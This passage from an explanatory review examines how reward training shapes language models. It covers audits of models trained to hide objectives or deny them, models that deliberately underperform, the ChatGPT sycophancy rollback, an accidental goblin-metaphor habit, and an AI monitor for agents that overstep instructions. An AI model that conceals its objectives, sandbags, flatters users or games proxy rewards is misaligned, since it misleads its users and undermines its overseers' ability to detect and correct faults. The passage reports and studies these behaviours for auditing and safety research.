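Højmark and colleagues knew which tendency they were looking for, but an auditor usually doesn't. A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues tested how much that matters. They taught a language model 52 invented facts about what reward models score highly, for example that they rate recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The model then behaved in ways that would score well if these facts were true. The researchers trained it to conceal this objective and asked four teams with different access to find out what was wrong with it. Three of the four succeeded, but *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search could take tens of hours of researchers' time.

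Kocher and colleagues offer a faster first step for auditors who also have the model from before training. They run both models on ordinary web text and record which tokens the trained model gives a higher probability than the original does, even where the text is unrelated to the hidden objective. On an open copy of Marks and colleagues' model, the tokens that most often became more probable relate to at least a third of the 52 biases and include "AI", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate". An auditor without the list of biases, which the researchers used to match the tokens, would still have to work out what "chocolate" meant.

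In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or cheating on programming tests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They were all also trained not to confess, by one of two methods, which made 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2). An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it named ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any was right.

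The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another AI model write many opening passages, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read the target's internal activity helped with some models but did less well overall. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence, but the agent ignored or misread it.

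Success also depended heavily on how the target model had been trained. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest group had learned its behaviour from conversations and had then received training that favoured concealing it and penalised confessing it. On that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

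These rates could be too low for today's best auditors, since the agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They could also be too high, because behaviours that researchers implant on purpose may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, and because allowing ten guesses is generous. Every target model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Kocher and colleagues describe another auditing game, in which only some of the five models were deliberately underperforming. The auditors had to say which, and classified only one of the five correctly. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a policy has no hidden objective.

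### Which changes come from the reward

If researchers compare a finished chatbot only with its original model, they can't tell which changes the reward caused. Most of the change in bias and truthfulness that Li and colleagues found happened before any reward was used. Yang and colleagues found that imitation often changed sycophancy more than preference training did. Most of the change in privacy came after imitation, so that result is better evidence about the effect of preference training.

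Testing the policy immediately before and after reward training removes the effect of imitation, but the difference between the two results still depends on the reward, the prompts, the length of training and the KL penalty. In the o3 run, the early and late versions differ by everything that happened between them, so comparing them can't show which rewards made the model attend to its grader. To isolate one cause, researchers have to repeat the training and change only that cause. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) describes such a design for DPO, in which the number of comparisons about privacy varies while the base model, the training method and the other data stay fixed.

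Even a well-controlled experiment may not trace a model's habit to a single cause. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the starting model tends to use a certain keyword in its better answers. People prefer those answers for their quality, but their choices don't show why, so the reward model learns to favour the keyword as well as the quality. PPO and DPO then raise the keyword's frequency to nearly 100%, which means the starting model and the learned reward both contribute to the habit.

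## Deployed systems: two published investigations by OpenAI

When a fault appears in a released product, the developer has to work backwards from the behaviour to its cause. OpenAI has published two such investigations, and in both it blamed the fault at least partly on a reward. One concerns an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The other concerns a habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI first measured in GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and still found in GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

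### Users' ratings as a reward

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time of the first incident. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates such models by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals at once. Some signals concern whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

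The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not say what the primary signal measured.

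A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of two signals. The primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.4 above the frank one. If the ratings have weight $w$, the frank answer leads by

$$0.3(1-w)-0.4w=0.3-0.7w.$$

If the reference policy produces both answers equally often and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy without ratings gives the frank answer 20 times as often as the flattering one. Giving the ratings a weight of $w=0.3$ reduces this ratio to 2.5. The flattering answer becomes more common than the frank one once $w$ passes 0.43, and is 1.6 times as common at $w=0.5$.

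Testing each change by itself can miss such a reversal. If the frank answer leads by 0.3 and two changes each reduce that lead by 0.2, either change alone leaves it ahead by 0.1, but both together put it behind by 0.1.

User ratings also differ from paid labellers' comparisons. A thumbs-up applies to one answer, so it doesn't directly show whether the user would have preferred a franker one. Conversations are often about the user, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rate advice more highly when it takes their side. A rating also reflects the user's reaction at one moment. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

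### A launch that passed its tests

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions about topics such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

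The A/B test was a weak check on this reward because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to win approval should get good ratings whether or not its answers are better. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 about testing a model with the same judges whose feedback trained it.

In the remaining, informal check, experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it behaved, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the measurements were positive. It released the update because users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

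Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less flattering account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions on users. One, known internally as HH, won because people preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. According to three employees, it set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The two accounts can overlap, but they differ on how specific the warning was, and ignoring a specific warning is harder to excuse.

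OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but HH's results complicate that remedy, because HH had done well on daily return visits as well as on immediate preference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people, run by OpenAI with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may be a result of people's problems rather than their cause, but either way, a high rate of return is poor evidence that a chatbot is good for its users.

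### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

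OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a late-March release known as GG, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called GG and other versions too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Did the promised changes work?

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give expert testers' impressions more weight, consider an early testing phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates.

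The clearest follow-up came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, and the GPT-5 model that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

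These are large improvements, though OpenAI measured them itself and described the A/B figures as preliminary. The sycophancy score has also become a proxy reward, which leaves it open to reward hacking. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the reduction in obvious flattery but warns that training against the visible form may eventually leave a subtler one that users don't notice. Detecting this subtler flattery would require a test that wasn't used in training.

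OpenAI also faced pressure in the other direction, from users who found GPT-5 cold and wanted GPT-4o back. The company restored GPT-4o for paying users and made GPT-5 friendlier with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said in a notice, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI (2026) later explained that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. When the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but more than 20,000 people signed petitions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

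It is hard to train a model to sound friendlier without also making it less honest, though the two need not go together. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they endorsed false beliefs more often, but their scores on standard benchmarks held up. Offline tests like those OpenAI relied on in April 2025 could therefore miss these problems.

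Independent tests of later models are less encouraging than OpenAI's own. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds that every language model tested gave users more considerations for their view than against it. Among models released since 2024, sycophancy showed no significant trend ($p=0.136$). On average, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were more sycophantic than 64.8% of the other models. That figure combines an older model with a newer one, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved between them.

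Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models in *FIGS*, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Another AI model played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages, adapting to the tested model's replies. An AI judge then scored separately whether the model gave way without good reason and whether it acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. The table shows the share of conversations in which Astra failed each test under three system prompts.

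| System prompt | Gave way or flattered | Ignored or misread the user's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accurate and proportionately warm | 8.2% | no higher than ordinary |

Across the eight models, sycophancy rates under the ordinary prompt ranged from 26.2% to 64.4%, and Astra's was among the lower ones. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke failure, so these rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. They tuned the third prompt to their own scoring rules, so its result may not carry over to other tests. Still, changing the instructions removed most of Astra's sycophancy, which suggests that the model can often identify the better answer but favours the agreeable one by default. Of the failures that the judge cited across all models, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss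 them.

OpenAI has good evidence that, by its own measure, it reduced sycophancy between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Nobody has published an independent comparison that used the same test on models from April 2025 to the present. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

OpenAI broadened its tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a check for emotional reliance on the chatbot in October 2025, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests on emotional reliance and mental health in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. These tests address specific harms that OpenAI had already identified, but meanwhile a fault that nobody was looking for was spreading through the same series of models.

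### Where the goblins came from

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain this. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the search. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors and could be charming in a single use, and OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming.

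It became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI examined where the words occurred and found them concentrated among people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". This means that an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response in any other style:

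$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78.$$

The personality's system prompt could explain some of this, since it asked for playful language and a sense of the world's strangeness. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. This figure does not measure how strong the preference was, and OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference in reward.

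#### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. The company tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though from a much lower starting point without it. The same network produces both kinds of response, and an adjustment that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

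Reusing the model's outputs for training could then strengthen the habit. If reinforcement learning rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded responses happen to mention goblins, the model mentions goblins more often. When developers use some of its responses as example answers for later training, a model that imitates them starts its own reinforcement learning with the habit already established. OpenAI searched the example answers used for GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become habits too, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

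The usual KL penalty offers little protection against such a loop. Suppose each round of reward training multiplies the odds of a creature word by $e$, or about 2.7, and the resulting policy becomes the reference policy for the next round. After four rounds the odds have grown by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, although each round incurred only a small penalty. This example exaggerates the effect, because developers reuse only some outputs and mix them with other data. OpenAI has not reported how much of the increase came from reuse and how much from direct transfer between prompts.

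OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and had already learned the habit. Although it never had a Nerdy setting at release, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy style. Employees noticed immediately when they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention any animals or creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

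### Two faults compared

| | GPT-4o update | Creature words |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward was meant to capture | Whether an answer had served the user well | A playful, nerdy style |
| What it also favoured | Agreement and flattery | Goblins, gremlins and similar metaphors |
| What failed to reveal it | Offline evaluations and A/B tests | Evaluations and training measurements, which showed no sudden change |
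| Who noticed | Some expert testers before release, then users | Users who disliked the tone, a safety researcher, and later other staff |
| From release to a published cause | About a week | About five months |

The difference in time probably has several causes. The flattery was severe and followed a single update, so OpenAI had an obvious place to look. Mentions of goblins were rare at first and increased over several releases, and few users would report an odd metaphor.

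OpenAI's investigation of the creature words was slower than its GPT-4o investigation and produced better evidence. For the creature words, OpenAI compared rewarded outputs for the same tasks and tracked the habit through training. For GPT-4o, it named several changes that might have contributed and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post reports the most direct test, which would be to retrain the model without the suspect reward, leaving everything else unchanged.

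The two rewards also failed at different points. With GPT-4o, the ratings were misleading because many users approved of flattering answers, so better scoring could not have fixed the problem. In the goblin case, nobody had asked for goblins. The error was in how a reward scored the intended style, which better scoring could have fixed.

### What the investigations say about OpenAI's checks

Both posts are arguably signs that OpenAI has a working process for finding and correcting faults. It withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, published an explanation of its mistake and later trained GPT-5 to avoid the same fault. The developer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first post about the update thin, but Willison (2025) compared the follow-up to a good engineering report on a service failure. In the goblin investigation, OpenAI traced a strange habit to a particular reward, a connection that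 outside researchers would have struggled to make without access to the training runs. OpenAI says the work also gave it new tools for auditing its models. Few companies have described their training rewards in this much detail.

However, people found both faults after routine checks had missed them. In GPT-4o's case, some of those people were OpenAI employees who raised concerns before release, and the company overruled them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so the test OpenAI lacked was possible with existing methods. In the goblin case, OpenAI counted the right words in November because one researcher happened to have seen them, then took months to find the reward responsible. Routinely comparing word frequencies between successive models might have revealed the problem even if nobody suspected it, much as Kocher and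 colleagues' method picked out "chocolate" in a model with hidden biases.

The unfavourable reading is stronger on how well OpenAI noticed faults, and the favourable reading is stronger on how well it traced their causes. Noticing faults matters more for whether a learned reward can be trusted, because a company can't trace the cause of a fault it hasn't noticed.

OpenAI has some evidence on how well it can detect faults it has not identified in advance. For GPT-5.5, it used an AI monitor to look for misbehaviour by coding agents, with a separate category for problems not on the monitor's list. To test this, OpenAI removed known kinds of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions one at a time. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a severity of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, the level at which people usually review them. OpenAI is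 adding stages to flag unusual lower-scoring cases for reviewers. The test covered agents that overstep their instructions, and the monitor might not detect a harmless habit such as using goblin metaphors.

### Evidence from companies' own reports

Unlike laboratory experiments, reports like these can show that a reward used to train a commercial product with hundreds of millions of users produced behaviour its developers did not want. They also reveal causes that depend on how a company works, such as combining changes that were tested separately and using one model's outputs to train the next.

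The two reports are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI chose which incidents to investigate and publish, and the reports give no estimate of how many it left out. It did not release the ratings, the reward scores or the intermediate models, so nobody else can check its explanation or test another one. Outside accounts can add a lot. The interviews by Hill and Valentino-DeVries revealed the rate of daily return and the concerns about the version OpenAI restored, which OpenAI's posts don't mention.

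Both faults were also unusually easy to see. Anyone can count the word "goblin", and the flattery in HH was so extreme that users joked about it. A reward that made a model slightly too confident, or slightly too quick to side with the user, would be harder to notice. GG, the version before HH, had been in use for about a month when OpenAI brought it back, and its sycophancy had not led to a rollback.
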